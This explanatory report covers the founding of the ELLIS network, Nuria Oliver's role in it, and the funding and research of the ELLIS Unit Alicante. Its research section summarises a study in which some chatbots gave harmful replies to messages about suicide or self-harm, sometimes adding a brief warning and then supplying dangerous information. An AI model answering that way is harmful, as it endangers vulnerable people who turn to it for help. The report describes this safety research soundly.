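# Nuria Oliver and the founding of ELLIS and the ELLIS Unit Alicante

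## What is ELLIS, and what part did Nuria Oliver play in founding it?

The European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, or ELLIS, is a network of European researchers in machine learning, the building of computer systems that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Most modern AI is based on machine learning. Scientists proposed ELLIS in an open letter in April 2018 and founded it as an association that December, hoping to keep first-rate AI research in Europe. Its members work at universities, research institutes and companies rather than in a single laboratory. The network has 43 sites in 16 countries, according to ELLIS Unit Graz's *About ELLIS*.

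Nuria Oliver, a Spanish computer scientist, is vice-president of ELLIS and directs its unit in Alicante. She trained as a telecommunications engineer in Madrid and earned her doctorate at the MIT Media Lab. According to *Nuria Oliver*, a profile by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), she was a researcher at Microsoft Research in Redmond, spent more than eight years as a scientific director in the research arm of the telecoms company Telefónica, and led data science research across Vodafone from 2017 to 2019. She models and predicts human behaviour from data and studies how people and computers interact. She is the named inventor on 40 patents, according to Fundación Banco Sabadell's *CV*. She spent most of her career before ELLIS in company laboratories, and the people who proposed ELLIS were worried that such employers were attracting researchers away from universities.

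### The open letter of April 2018

The letter appeared on 24 April 2018, and ELLIS (2018) keeps the text on its website. Its signatories argued that machine learning was driving a technological revolution on which much of Europe's future competitiveness would depend, and that Europe was falling behind. Many of the best laboratories and places to do a doctorate were in North America, and both North America and China were investing far more. Science|Business' *New artificial intelligence lab aims to keep top minds in Europe* cites European Commission figures for 2016 that put investment at €2.4 billion to €3.2 billion in Europe, almost €10 billion in Asia and €18 billion in the United States.

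The signatories also worried that basic research was moving from universities to companies, which offered higher salaries and a good deal of scientific freedom. Most of the leading companies in the field had American or Chinese owners. When a professor left for one of them, Europe lost both a researcher and someone to train the next generation.

The wording has softened over time. In an earlier version, which survives in a copy of ELLIS's *Initiative to establish a European Lab for Learning & Intelligent Systems*, the signatories wrote that "most" of the top laboratories were in North America and that all the leading companies were under American or Chinese control. The current text changes these to "many" of the laboratories and most of the companies. The signatories also originally suggested France and Germany as the core of the new body, but an invitation to other countries has replaced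 that passage.

As a remedy, the signatories wanted a new institution modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), an organisation that states set up by agreement and pay for. EMBL runs laboratories at six sites in Europe. Each ELLIS laboratory was to reach at least the size of a large institute of the Max Planck Society, Germany's main organisation for basic research, with about €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget growing to €30 million over the first ten years. The host country would pay for the buildings and running costs. The signatories hoped that the European Union, governments, foundations and companies would contribute to fellowships and studentships.

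Much of the plan concerned jobs. ELLIS would offer outstanding young researchers permanent posts early, with a path from the equivalent of assistant professor to full professor. Committees of scientists from other countries would choose the fellows, so that no national clique could push its own candidate through. Researchers could divide their time between ELLIS and a company, publish their findings, and start firms. ELLIS would keep only a modest share in a firm if it was formed in a partner country. The signatories thought there was "no shortage of funding for AI research" as such, but that outstanding people were scarce and large budgets would help ELLIS compete for them.

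### What the scientists founded in Montreal

ELLIS started in 2018, as the signatories had wanted, but as a professional association rather than an intergovernmental laboratory. ELLIS (2018) announced the formation of the association, which would organise and build the laboratory, on 6 December 2018 at NeurIPS, the main international conference on machine learning. Scientists could form an association themselves, but the laboratory needed governments to sign an agreement and commit money for decades, and none had done so. Science|Business reported that month that ELLIS had no announced funding and would begin with a few doctoral places and fellowships paid for by industry.

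The launch release shows that ELLIS was founded in 2018 and gives the date as 6 December. A slide in ELLIS's 2021 presentation, *European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems*, gives 4 December, perhaps because the scientists met two days before they made the announcement. Some later accounts mistakenly put the founding in 2019, including the introduction to an interview by AQUÍ Medios de Comunicación, *Entrevista> Nuria Oliver / Directora de la Fundación Ellis Alicante*.

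The founders kept to the larger plan. In April 2019, after meeting the head of government of the German state of Baden-Württemberg in Stuttgart, they published a list of requests, ELLIS's *Leading European AI scientists issue a call to action* (2019). Among other things, they asked for €25 million of computing equipment that year from a country of Germany's size. They also conceded that a laboratory like EMBL would require strong commitment from national governments and coordination between them. In the meantime they proposed smaller "units" at existing institutes, with budgets of at least €1.5 million a year, a twentieth of the €30 million in the open letter. When ELLIS (2019) announced the first units in December, it still described them as a step towards an intergovernmental programme with several institutes.

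The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, launched in Germany in July 2023, came closest to the original scale. It has a €100 million endowment, according to Tübingen AI Center's *First Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gGmbH as Hector-Endowed Fellows*, but the money came from a private donor, the Hector Foundation, rather than a group of states. EMBL itself has become a partner of ELLIS. The heads of the two organisations signed a memorandum of understanding on AI in the life sciences, according to EMBL's *New strategic partnership for AI in the sciences*.

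### How the network works

The association is called the ELLIS Society. Every two years its members elect a board, which is responsible for strategy, governance and finances. ELLIS does its scientific work through research programmes, a doctoral programme and its units, and companies are involved in all of them to some degree.

A research programme is a group of about 10 to 15 scientists from different countries who work on one area, such as robot learning, health or computer vision, under two or three directors. ELLIS began with 11 of them in 2019, after a review led by Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian deep-learning pioneer. The model was a programme of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research that had helped to start the rise of deep learning. Baden-Württemberg gave €1 million, or about €90,000 per programme, which allowed each one to hold one workshop in 2019 and two in 2020. In their Stuttgart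 list, the scientists had asked governments for €2 million a year per programme from 2020. A programme of this kind pays for scientists with salaries elsewhere to meet regularly and work together, but doesn't employ a research team as a laboratory would. This is cheap and may well be useful.

The doctoral programme has a similar structure. It builds on universities' existing graduate schools, and the universities award the degrees. Candidates apply once a year through a single ELLIS portal, or a supervisor in the network nominates a student who has already started. Every student has two supervisors. Students on the academic track spend at least six months at an institution abroad. Those on the industry track spend at least six months in a company's European laboratory and at least half of their time with the academic partner. According to the 2021 presentation, the first central round drew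 1,339 applicants in 2020, alongside 50 nominations, and the programme had 75 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers with 85 advisors across 14 countries. The Stuttgart plan had been for 200 students at €10 million a year, with central funds covering half the cost of each student. The presentation instead lists a mobility fund of €605,000.

Units are the network's local bases. A site becomes one after scientists from other countries have reviewed its proposal and it has secured local funding of at least €1.5 million a year for five years. It sets aside a fifth of this for exchanges, workshops and other joint activities, so the units fund the network and not the other way round. By September 2020 there were 30 units, with commitments of some €300 million over five years, according to the Bernstein Network, a German association for computational neuroscience. ELLIS described the first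 units' commitments as coming from their own budgets, so an unknown part of the total may be money that the institutions would have spent on AI anyway. The next section explains how Alicante became one of the first units without a large AI institute to build on.

The companies that backed ELLIS at its launch included Audi, Bosch and Siemens, but also Amazon, Facebook and Google, which were hiring away the researchers ELLIS wanted to keep. Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen and the first president of ELLIS, admitted to Science|Business that the companies would recruit through ELLIS. He said they would recruit anyway, and that it was better that students did their internships in a European laboratory than in an American one.

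### CAIRNE, the other initiative of 2018

On 18 June 2018, eight weeks after the ELLIS letter, a second group published its own letter. *600 Experts in Artificial Intelligence Sign a Letter Calling for European Action*, a release from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), names the letter's initiators as Holger Hoos of Leiden University, Morten Irgens of Oslo Metropolitan University and Philipp Slusallek of DFKI. They called for a Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE), which is now called CAIRNE.

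Both groups believed that Europe was investing too little and that economic strength in AI depended on excellent basic research. They promised to endorse each other's proposals and coordinate their efforts.

They differed over what to fund. CAIRNE's founders wanted money for every area of AI, including systems that reason with explicit logical rules. One of their supporters, Luc De Raedt of KU Leuven, argued that deep learning would never be enough by itself, because a self-driving car, for example, has to reason about traffic law. The ELLIS signatories preferred to concentrate on learning, which they saw as the main cause of the current revolution and the best chance of approaching human-level intelligence. The two positions overlapped in practice, since by April 2021 ELLIS had a programme on symbolic machine learning, which combines learning with rule-based methods.

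The other difference was in the facilities each group wanted. CAIRNE's founders asked for one large central facility with computers and data, open to researchers from all over Europe but without permanent scientific staff. Slusallek compared it to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The ELLIS plan was for several institutes in different countries, each with its own scientists. Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020) reported that researchers were still arguing about this in February 2020, when the European Commission was considering a central hub.

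### Oliver's part in the founding

ELLIS today calls Oliver a co-founder. The documents of 2018 give a thinner picture of what she did.

It is not certain that Oliver signed the open letter. Early coverage, such as TechHQ's *Scientists call for establishment of European AI lab*, gave the number of signatories as 20, while Nature's *Europe’s AI researchers launch professional body over fears of falling behind* (2018) put it at almost 200 by December. *Initiative to establish a European Lab for Learning & Intelligent Systems*, an announcement by the south-west German research alliance Cyber Valley, names Germany, France, Britain, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland, but not Spain. This does not rule her out, as she was working for a multinational company and the list of signatories grew.

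In its launch release of 6 December 2018, ELLIS listed Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Zoubin Ghahramani, Sepp Hochreiter, Cordelia Schmid, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Schölkopf, Max Welling "and many more" as leading researchers who had assembled to found the society. Oliver appears several pages later, among the statements of support, as Vodafone's director of research in data science. She wrote that Europe "urgently needs to invest" in training, attracting and keeping the best AI researchers, and she backed ELLIS as a way to do this.

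The position of Oliver's statement in the release is weak evidence that she was endorsing ELLIS as a friendly outsider from industry, because Schölkopf, Hochreiter and Welling, who were plainly founders, have statements in the same part. The founding group also extended beyond the seven, so quite a number of people could call themselves co-founders. The University of Edinburgh's *European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS) launched with Informatics researchers* (2018) names two of that university's professors, Amos Storkey and Chris Williams, among the researchers who established ELLIS in Montreal.

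The evidence for Oliver's role is much firmer from 2019. She became one of the three directors of the programme on Human-centric Machine Learning, with Plamen Angelov of Lancaster University and Adrian Weller of Cambridge. When the network presented its first units in Vancouver in December 2019, she was listed as a unit director and appeared in the group photograph with Schölkopf, Welling, Hochreiter and the Turing Award winners Bengio and Yann LeCun. ELLIS (2020) was calling her a co-founder by 28 January 2020, less than fourteen months after Montreal, so the title was not a courtesy added years later, when she already held high office.

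It is less clear when she joined the board. An undated copy of Wikipedia's *European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems*, from when the network had 30 units, lists four board members: Barbara Caputo, Oliver, Schölkopf and Welling. This suggests that she joined in late 2020 or soon after, though an old encyclopedia page is weak evidence and she may have joined earlier. She was already vice-president when the members re-elected her at a general assembly in July. ELLIS's report of the vote doesn't give the year, but it was almost certainly 2022, because the computer scientist Serge Belongie first won his seat in the same vote and ELLIS's *American AI expert sets his sights on Europe* says he joined the board that year.

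In 2025 Belongie succeeded Schölkopf as president, and ELLIS (2025) confirmed Oliver as vice-president for another two years. ELLIS's *Meet the Board* (2025) again describes her as a co-founder. However, ELLIS credits Schölkopf with "the key role" in bringing Europe's scattered AI researchers together, and nothing from 2018 suggests that Oliver started or led the initiative. Most likely, she belonged to a large founding group and became one of its central members during the following year. ELLIS's *Nuria Oliver* shows that she is also still a fellow, a unit director and a programme director. According to ELLIS's *Organisation*, she is in charge of corporate relations and sponsorship, which fits her experience at three large technology and telecoms companies.

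## How was the Alicante unit created, and who pays for it?

The Alicante unit began as a bid from a city without a large AI institute. When ELLIS invited proposals for its first research units in 2019, it received 28 from 13 countries. Each proposal had the required local funding of at least €1.5 million a year, including €300,000 for network activities. In December ELLIS announced the 17 sites its evaluation committee had selected, including Alicante, Oxford, ETH Zürich and Tübingen. Alicante was the only site in Spain. No site in France, Italy or Portugal was selected in that round, although the Italian Institute of Technology was still under review.

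The Generalitat Valenciana, the government of Spain's Valencian region, was to provide the money behind the bid. Oliver told AQUÍ Medios de Comunicación that the Generalitat was already working on an AI strategy, that the ELLIS plan fitted it well, and that the government offered the minimum funding a bid needed. Other sites offered more on average. The 17 units together committed well over €200 million for five years, an average of more than €2.3 million a year each. Many of them also had professors and buildings that a university already paid for, whereas Alicante started almost from nothing.

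### A foundation instead of a university group

On 25 May 2020 Oliver and the regional president, Ximo Puig, presented the new body by videoconference. It is a private non-profit foundation, formally named Fundación de la Comunitat Valenciana Unidad ELLIS Alicante. According to ELLIS Alicante (2020), 40 founders gave €1,000 each, and the Generalitat committed €1.5 million a year, hoping to encourage private donations. Oliver said at the launch that private funding was "absolutely necessary" for the foundation to last.

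The number of founders is slightly uncertain. In Nayar Systems' *Interview with Nuria Oliver* (2022), Oliver spoke of 35 individuals and one legal entity. The foundation's accounts record a founding endowment of €42,000. Whatever the exact number of founders, their gifts would have covered only about ten days of the promised regional budget.

Oliver chose a foundation mainly for its flexibility. She told AQUÍ Medios de Comunicación that in Spain this legal form gives an employer the most room to offer internationally competitive working conditions, and that Alicante was the only ELLIS unit with its own legal personality. She told Nayar Systems she wanted to offer internationally competitive salaries, little bureaucracy, no teaching load, intellectual freedom, and enough financial stability for projects lasting several years. Technology companies were her main competitors for staff, and she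 thought a centre had to come close to what they offered.

The statutes have the same purpose. Under article 5, the foundation is to do excellent research on AI and help Europe become a prominent player in the field. To do this, it "will have to" pay researchers globally competitive salaries. It must also leave them free to work with companies, start their own and hold posts in them. The foundation also aims to benefit the regional economy by attracting, keeping and training researchers. Much of this comes from the 2018 ELLIS open letter, scaled down to one city.

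As an independent body, the foundation lacks the payroll, premises and right to award degrees that a university group has regardless of its grants. Its doctoral students therefore enrol at universities such as the University of Alicante, and it must raise the money for every salary itself. Its five unpaid trustees include Bernhard Schölkopf, the first president of ELLIS. Oliver runs the foundation as director but is not a trustee.

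From March 2020 to April 2022, Oliver was also the regional president's commissioner for AI and data science in the fight against COVID-19. For nearly two years of that time, she advised the head of the government that was her foundation's main funder. ELLIS had accepted the bid, with the region's commitment behind it, three months before she took the post, so the post can't explain that commitment. The region's first grant, in December 2020, was for AI research on COVID-19. According to ELLIS Alicante's *Transparency Portal*, the grant also helped pay for setting up the foundation and its website.

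### What the region promised and what the foundation kept

Because the Generalitat names the foundation in its annual budget, it can award the money without a competition. Each award covers one calendar year. The foundation has to justify what it spends in that year and return the rest.

The table shows each award and how much of it remained after the foundation gave up or repaid money. The figures up to 2023 are based on ELLIS Alicante's *Cuentas anuales 2023*, and those for 2024 and 2025 on its 2025 accounts, *Balance de PYMESFL a 31 de diciembre de 2025 y 2024*.

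| Year | Award | Date of award | Amount the foundation used and kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €120,000 | 4 December 2020 | about €61,000 |
| 2021 | €1.5 million | 1 September 2021 | about €96,000 |
| 2022 | €1.5 million | 21 November 2022 | about €353,000 |
| 2023 | €1.5 million | 9 December 2023 | about €367,000 |
| 2024 | €500,000 | 4 December 2024 | €400,000 |
| 2025 | €380,000 | 19 November 2025 | about €380,000 |
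| 2026 | no amount in the accounts for 2025 | – | – |

The promised €1.5 million a year would have come to €7.5 million from 2021 to 2025. The Generalitat formally awarded €5.38 million for those years, and the foundation used and kept about €1.6 million, slightly more than one year of the promised funding.

In both 2021 and 2022, the foundation gave up half of the €1.5 million at the outset and then failed to spend most of the rest. In May 2023 it voluntarily returned €517,283 of the 2021 grant, and that September it repaid another €136,750, plus interest, after the Generalitat reviewed its claims. It also left €392,077 of the 2022 grant unspent. For 2023 it justified spending of only €366,896, which the Generalitat paid by writing off part of what the foundation still owed from 2022, so the foundation received little or no new cash from the 2023 award.

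The size of that award is uncertain. The 2023 accounts put it at €460,000 in the list of agreements but at €1.5 million in the note on grants. The larger figure is probably right, because the following year's accounts repeat it. The 2024 list also gives €460,000 for an agreement that was actually worth €500,000, so the lists look unreliable.

The foundation disputes one of the repayments. The Generalitat reclaimed €58,643 of the €120,000 for 2020. The foundation paid in June 2022 but then took the case to the region's high court. The court had not ruled when the foundation drew up its 2023 accounts, and no refund of that size appears in the accounts for 2024 or 2025.

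### Why the gap opened

Late awards explain much of the gap. The Generalitat made none of its awards for 2021 to 2025 before September, and four of the five came in the second half of November or in December. The 2022 grant arrived on 21 November, so it was of little use for hiring someone in January 2022, and the foundation couldn't keep the unspent part for the next year. For 2023, ELLIS Alicante explained that the Generalitat ratified the agreement on 9 December and still hadn't paid the advance when the foundation prepared its accounts, and that doubts about its cash had prevented some of the planned work. The same problem probably led the foundation to give up half the grant in 2021 and 2022, but the accounts contain no reason for those decisions.

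Nayar Systems happened to publish its magazine interview with Oliver on the day of the 2022 award. Her foundation lacked the financial stability that she said researchers needed.

Recruitment may have been a second obstacle. Oliver said in the same interview that expert AI researchers were extremely scarce and that ELLIS set a very demanding standard. According to ELLIS Alicante's *Cuentas anuales 2022*, the foundation planned for 21 employees that year but had 8, and it spent €382,000 of the €995,000 it had budgeted for staff. Either late funding or a shortage of candidates could explain these figures, and the accounts don't show which mattered more.

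In 2024 the award itself fell by two thirds. The foundation had planned on €850,000 of public money for that year. ELLIS Alicante's *Cuentas Anuales de PYMES-ESFL del ejercicio 2024* states that the agreement was smaller than expected and came late in the year, which again limited the foundation's work. In 2025 the grant was €40,000 below the foundation's estimate, which also limited its work.

The government has given less explanation. Generalitat Valenciana's *Proyecto de convenio entre la Generalitat, a través de la Conselleria*, the text of the 2024 agreement, is favourable to the foundation. It presents the unit as part of the region's plan to attract AI researchers from around the world and endorses ELLIS's goal of European technological sovereignty, the ability to develop and govern key technology without depending on foreign states or companies. The €500,000 comes from two lines in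 the regional budget: €400,000 for running costs and €100,000 for research. Neither the introduction nor the clause on the amount mentions the earlier €1.5 million.

The Generalitat may have cut the grant to roughly what the foundation had managed to spend. The €400,000 for running costs was close to the €367,000 that the foundation had justified for 2023. If so, the late awards hurt the foundation in two ways, by leaving money unspent and then by making a smaller grant look sufficient. The foundation justified €400,000 in 2024, all for running costs, and the next year the Generalitat cut the research line from €100,000 to €10,000.

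This doesn't prove that Alicante broke ELLIS's rules. The commitment was for at least five years and may have ended by 2025. The region formally awarded the full sum for three of those years, and ELLIS may count other money, such as European grants. But the unit has been much smaller than the call described. It spent the most in 2024, about €765,000, which was roughly half the minimum. The €300,000 meant for network activities would have taken more than four fifths of the regional money it used in 2023.

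### The other funders and the state of the accounts

As the regional money fell short, the foundation found other sources. The Generalitat, which made the founding promise, provided about three quarters of the foundation's income in 2021 and a little under half in 2025. Total income more than doubled over the same period, and most of the growth came from other funders.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
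|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income from its own activity | €316,000 | €498,000 | €572,000 | €784,000 | €771,000 |
| Share from the Generalitat | 74% | 72% | 64% | 51% | 48% |
| Staff costs | €65,000 | €382,000 | €412,000 | €557,000 | €515,000 |
| Average number of employees | 4.8 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 10.2 | 8.9 |
| Equity at the end of the year | €55,000 | −€12,000 | −€96,000 | −€34,000 | €36,000 |

Intel, the American chip maker, was the second-largest funder in 2025, giving about €141,000 for two projects. This is a little awkward for a foundation whose parent network wants Europe to depend less on American technology. However, the agreements describe the money as unrestricted research gifts with open intellectual property, which suggests that Intel attached few conditions. The charitable foundation of Banco Sabadell, a Spanish bank, contributed about €104,000, mostly for doctoral scholarships.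 Another €103,000 came from ELIAS, a European Union research project that the University of Trento coordinates. A second European project, ELLIOT, is due to provide €596,250 between 2025 and 2029. At the end of 2025 the foundation had about €815,000 in unspent grants, more than a year's income.

The foundation's equity, the value of what it owns minus what it owes, was negative for three years in a row, mainly because of repayments to the Generalitat. In 2022 it lost €60,002, close to the €58,643 it had to repay from the 2020 grant. In 2023 it lost €88,031 after recording €141,312 in repayments, and without them it would have made a surplus. There is little sign in these figures that it was overspending on research.

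Late payment caused a more immediate shortage of cash. At the end of 2024 the Generalitat owed the foundation €400,000. The foundation had €10,244 in the bank, enough for about a week of staff costs, and had borrowed €169,602 on a credit line. Its managers and trustees still judged that it could continue, because they expected the Generalitat to provide any support it needed, as it had before. The €400,000 arrived in February 2025.

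Surpluses of €60,448 in 2024 and €56,313 in 2025 then brought equity back above zero. But the foundation's own funds, which exclude equipment grants, were €17,639 at the end of 2025, well below the €42,000 the founders had put in. The Generalitat was also slow to pay again. The foundation had received €152,000 of the €380,000 for 2025 by mid-May 2026.

The foundation has spent some of the new income on premises. It has moved from the University of Alicante's science park to offices in a technology district at the port. Its spending on rent and fees rose from about €16,000 in 2023 to €115,000 in 2024 and €117,000 in 2025, nearly a third of what the region now contributes.

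Most of the rest pays for staff. Staff costs in 2025, including social security, averaged about €58,000 per employee, but that average covers everyone from the director to doctoral students, so it doesn't show whether any one researcher earns a globally competitive salary. At the end of 2025 the foundation had nine employees: a director, an operations director, an office manager, four doctoral researchers and two postdoctoral researchers. It had not hired any of the established scientists whom the founders of ELLIS feared losing to American companies. Instead it trains early-career researchers and extends its small team through research visits, with agreements in 2025 covering universities such as Stuttgart, Umeå and Osaka.

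## What does the unit mean by human-centric AI, and what has it found?

The small team in Alicante studies how AI and people affect each other. The foundation uses "human-centric AI" to mean research that starts from people's behaviour, needs and rights and examines how AI affects them. *Alicante*, the ELLIS network's page about the unit, divides this work into three lines of research.

In "AI that understands us", researchers use data to model how people behave, individually or as a population. ELLIS Alicante's *2024 Annual Report* cites uses such as credit models that could help more people get loans, and forecasts of pandemics and economic crises. "AI that interacts with us" covers phones, personal assistants and chatbots, and how people use them. Under "AI that we trust", the unit studies discrimination, loss of privacy, opaque decisions, false information and the subliminal manipulation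 of behaviour, including by social network algorithms.

Much machine-learning research aims to make models more accurate on standard tests. The Alicante researchers use many of the same methods but also ask who gains and who loses. For example, engineers often combine several neural networks because together they tend to make fewer mistakes than any single one. In their 2025 paper *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Oliver and three co-authors, including the doctoral student Adrián Arnaiz-Rodríguez, studied whether this helps all groups of people equally. Another doctoral student, Gergely Németh, studied how well federated learning protects the people whose data it uses. This method trains a shared model without gathering everyone's data in one place.

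Oliver also uses the word "humanity-centric". The letterhead of a press release by ELLIS Alicante (2022) combines the two terms as "The Institute for Human(ity) Centric AI". In an essay for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Oliver explains that the name reflects the foundation's devotion to AI for social good, and that innovation should make the world better for everyone, not only for a few. "Human-centric" can mean simply designing a product around its user, while "humanity-centric" also includes people who never use the product but live with its effects. A beauty filter, for example, may please the person who applies it but still raise the standard by which people judge everyone else.

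### Choosing COVID-19 measures with AI

The best-known work on understanding people dates from the foundation's first year. Oliver's Valencian team won the $500,000 Pandemic Response Challenge while she was the region's COVID-19 commissioner. XPRIZE, which runs prize competitions, held the challenge in 2020 and 2021.

The teams had to help governments choose between measures such as closing schools and closing workplaces. In the final phase, each entry was a program that took a place, a period and the relative cost of each measure, and returned a schedule of measures. *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (2024) reports that 102 teams from 23 countries submitted 169 such programs. The challenge covered 235 countries and regions. The organisers wanted a range of plans, from low-cost plans that allowed more infections to high-cost plans that allowed fewer.

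The challenge followed a two-model method described in *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution* (2023). The first model learns to predict the course of the pandemic from Oxford University's records of what governments did. The second searches for measures that the first predicts will do well. Researchers can therefore test many policies without imposing them on anyone.

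A plan from such a system can only be as good as its predictions, which a new variant or a tired public could make wrong. Someone also has to tell the system how bad it is to close a school, which is a political judgement. So the prize is good evidence that the Valencian team built strong models for the task, but it doesn't show how many infections their advice prevented. *Discovering Effective Policies* does connect the challenge with an event outside the competition, the 2021 surge in Valencia.

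ELLIS Alicante lists the prize among its own achievements. This slightly overstates the foundation's role, since a wider Valencian team did the work and the foundation had hardly any staff yet.

### Beauty filters and the halo effect

Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people credit attractive people with unrelated good qualities such as intelligence. They call this the attractiveness halo effect. The effect is hard to measure because two people who differ in looks usually differ in many other ways. Aditya Gulati, who completed his doctorate under Oliver in 2025, avoided this problem by comparing each person with a filtered picture of themselves.

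In *What is Beautiful is Still Good* (2024), Gulati, Martínez-García and colleagues applied a popular beauty filter to 462 faces and recruited 2,748 people for the study. At least 25 people rated each picture for attractiveness, intelligence, trustworthiness and other qualities. The filter raised the attractiveness score of 96.1% of the faces and lowered none. Participants tended to see attractive people as more intelligent, trustworthy and happy, and the effect was stronger for women's faces.

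In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) then gave the same 924 pictures to seven open models that accept both images and text. They wrote 91 questions about jobs, character traits and conditions such as wealth. Each question forced the model to choose between two descriptions, such as whether the person was confident or insecure. They varied the order of the options and repeated every question, for a total of just over seven million prompts.

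The filter made a statistically significant difference in 83.8% of the scenarios on average, ranging from 79.1% for Microsoft's Phi 3.5 to 90.1% for DeepSeek's model. (The abstract gives 86.2%, but the results for the individual models average 83.8%.) The average was 92.6% in the 33 scenarios where the choice was between a good trait and a bad one. When the filter made a difference in those scenarios, it nearly always moved the model towards the good trait. All seven models relied more on attractiveness when judging women.

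These percentages count the scenarios in which the filter had a detectable effect, and do not measure how large the effect was. With 462 pairs of pictures and 12 answers to each picture, even a small shift can be statistically significant, so the 84% figure does not mean that the filter changed 84% of the answers. But chance can't explain the result, because at the threshold used it would produce about one false alarm in 91 scenarios.

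Attractiveness may not have been the only cause of the shifts. Gulati and colleagues treat it as the only difference between the two pictures of a person, but they also report that beauty filters make people look younger and make faces of different racial groups look more alike. The models' answers may partly reflect apparent age or traces of the editing. The models were fairly small, with 4 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The licence for the photographs forbade sending them to commercial services, so the study leaves out the most widely used systems. The models also had to guess from a photograph whether someone was confident, with no option to decline, which a recruiter would rarely ask of them.

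Still, all seven models treated a beauty filter as evidence of honesty or intelligence in most scenarios, without good reason. In later experiments with 12,000 artificial faces, Gulati found that image generators also link attractiveness with intelligence and trustworthiness, according to ELLIS Alicante's *2025 Annual Report*. Systems that guess a person's gender made more mistakes on less attractive faces, especially those of women who weren't white. Companies that test only for bias by sex, age and race would miss some of this.

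There is some tension in the unit's work on race. Gulati and colleagues sorted faces into fixed racial categories, and admit that these can't capture the diversity of society. In the same year, Oliver co-wrote a paper titled *The Categorization of Race in ML is a Flawed Premise*. But it is hard to see how anyone could measure racial bias without categories of some kind.

### Chatbots and people in crisis

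A third study concerns both how chatbots interact with people and whether people can trust them. Many people now take emotional problems to general chatbots, which are not designed or regulated as therapy. In *Between Help and Harm* (2025), Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues tested how five language models respond to someone who may be in a mental health crisis. The team included psychologists, a mental health practitioner and academics with experience of mental illness.

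They collected about 239,000 messages from 12 public datasets and narrowed them to a random test set of 2,044. One of the models, gpt-4o-mini, sorted these into six kinds of crisis or "no crisis". Each of the five models then answered every message three times, with no instructions or earlier conversation. gpt-4o-mini scored the 30,660 answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using the experts' criteria. For example, an answer to a suicidal message got full marks only if it was compassionate, checked for immediate danger and suggested help suited to the person's age and location.

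Most answers scored well, with averages between 4.55 and 4.94. The table shows how often each model got the lowest score. The column for all crisis messages combines the paper's figures for the six kinds of crisis.

| Model | All messages | All crisis messages | Suicidal thoughts | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 0.26% | 0.4% | 0.35% | 1.20% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.47% | 1.0% | 1.14% | 2.88% |
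| deepseek-v3.2 | 0.51% | 0.8% | 0.96% | 1.92% |
| llama-4-scout | 0.80% | 1.9% | 2.19% | 4.80% |
| grok-4-fast | 2.79% | 6.4% | 6.40% | 17.51% |

The rates for all messages make the models look safer than they are, because 60% of the messages involved no crisis. More than one in six of grok-4-fast's answers to messages about self-harm were harmful.

All five models had trouble with indirect messages. People in distress may ask for information without explaining why they want it, and the models often treated such questions as plain requests for facts. Sometimes grok-4-fast and llama-4-scout gave a short warning and then supplied the dangerous information anyway. The models also tended to recommend American helplines, although the researchers were not in the United States.

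Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a developer's safety work matters more than a model's size or whether its weights are open. The results fit this, since gpt-5-nano was the safest of the five models even though it was the smallest version in its family. But with only five models that differ in many ways at once, the study can't establish which factor matters most.

The more serious weakness is the use of gpt-4o-mini as judge. It doesn't seem to have favoured its own answers, which got the lowest average score. Its scores were within one point of the human experts' 84% of the time, while two experts were that close to each other 95% of the time. However, it also decided which messages showed a crisis, and if it missed one, it would have judged the answers by the wrong criteria. People find this labelling hard too. The four experts who labelled a sample of messages agreed with one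 another on only about two thirds of them, and gpt-4o-mini agreed with them slightly more often.

The test also included only 21 messages expressing violent thoughts and 19 describing risky behaviour, so the results for those categories could easily change with a new sample. A real crisis may unfold over a long conversation, which a test of single messages can't reproduce. The models date from July 2024 to September 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones. The method will probably stay useful longer than the ranking, because the team published its code and data and others can run the test on newer systems.

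The unit also builds chatbots. Lucile Favero, another of Oliver's doctoral students, is developing Maike, which is meant to teach by asking questions, as Socrates did, rather than giving answers. In 2025 she led the team that won an international contest for software that generates critical questions about an argument. It is not yet known whether students learn more from Maike. To find out, Favero plans to compare it with ordinary chatbots and traditional teaching, measuring how well students reason and how much they remember.

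### The ELLIOT project

In most of its published work on large models, the unit has tested systems that other organisations built. In 2025 it joined ELLIOT, a €25 million European Union project to build open foundation models, which are large models that other people can adapt to many tasks. These will handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. ELLIS Alicante (2025) says they could be useful in the media, Earth observation, autonomous systems and public services. A Greek research centre coordinates the project, and the partners plan to train young researchers through the ELLIS doctoral programme, according to CISPA, a German centre for cybersecurity research.

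Alicante's share of the budget is less than 3%, so it can hardly be one of the main builders. It may have more influence if the partners use its methods to look for bias and unsafe answers before they release a model, when these faults are easier to fix.

### What the focus covers and leaves out

One could object that "human-centric" is too broad to guide research. Nearly every AI system affects somebody, so a team of nine can't use the term to decide whether to study pandemics, chatbots or censorship. Some of the unit's work would also fit in any machine-learning group. For example, Arnaiz-Rodríguez won a best-paper award in 2025 for work with Federico Errica on common beliefs in graph machine learning, which deals with data in the form of networks.

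Oliver writes in her essay that her own rule is to work on questions with a clear social application, which is hardly narrower than "human-centric AI". In practice, the doctoral projects focus the research more than the label does. Gulati spent several years on one bias and could reuse the faces from his study of people when he tested AI models. Németh likewise spent several years on privacy in federated learning. The unit therefore has some depth in a handful of subjects, but the choice of subjects seems to depend a good deal on which students come to Alicante.

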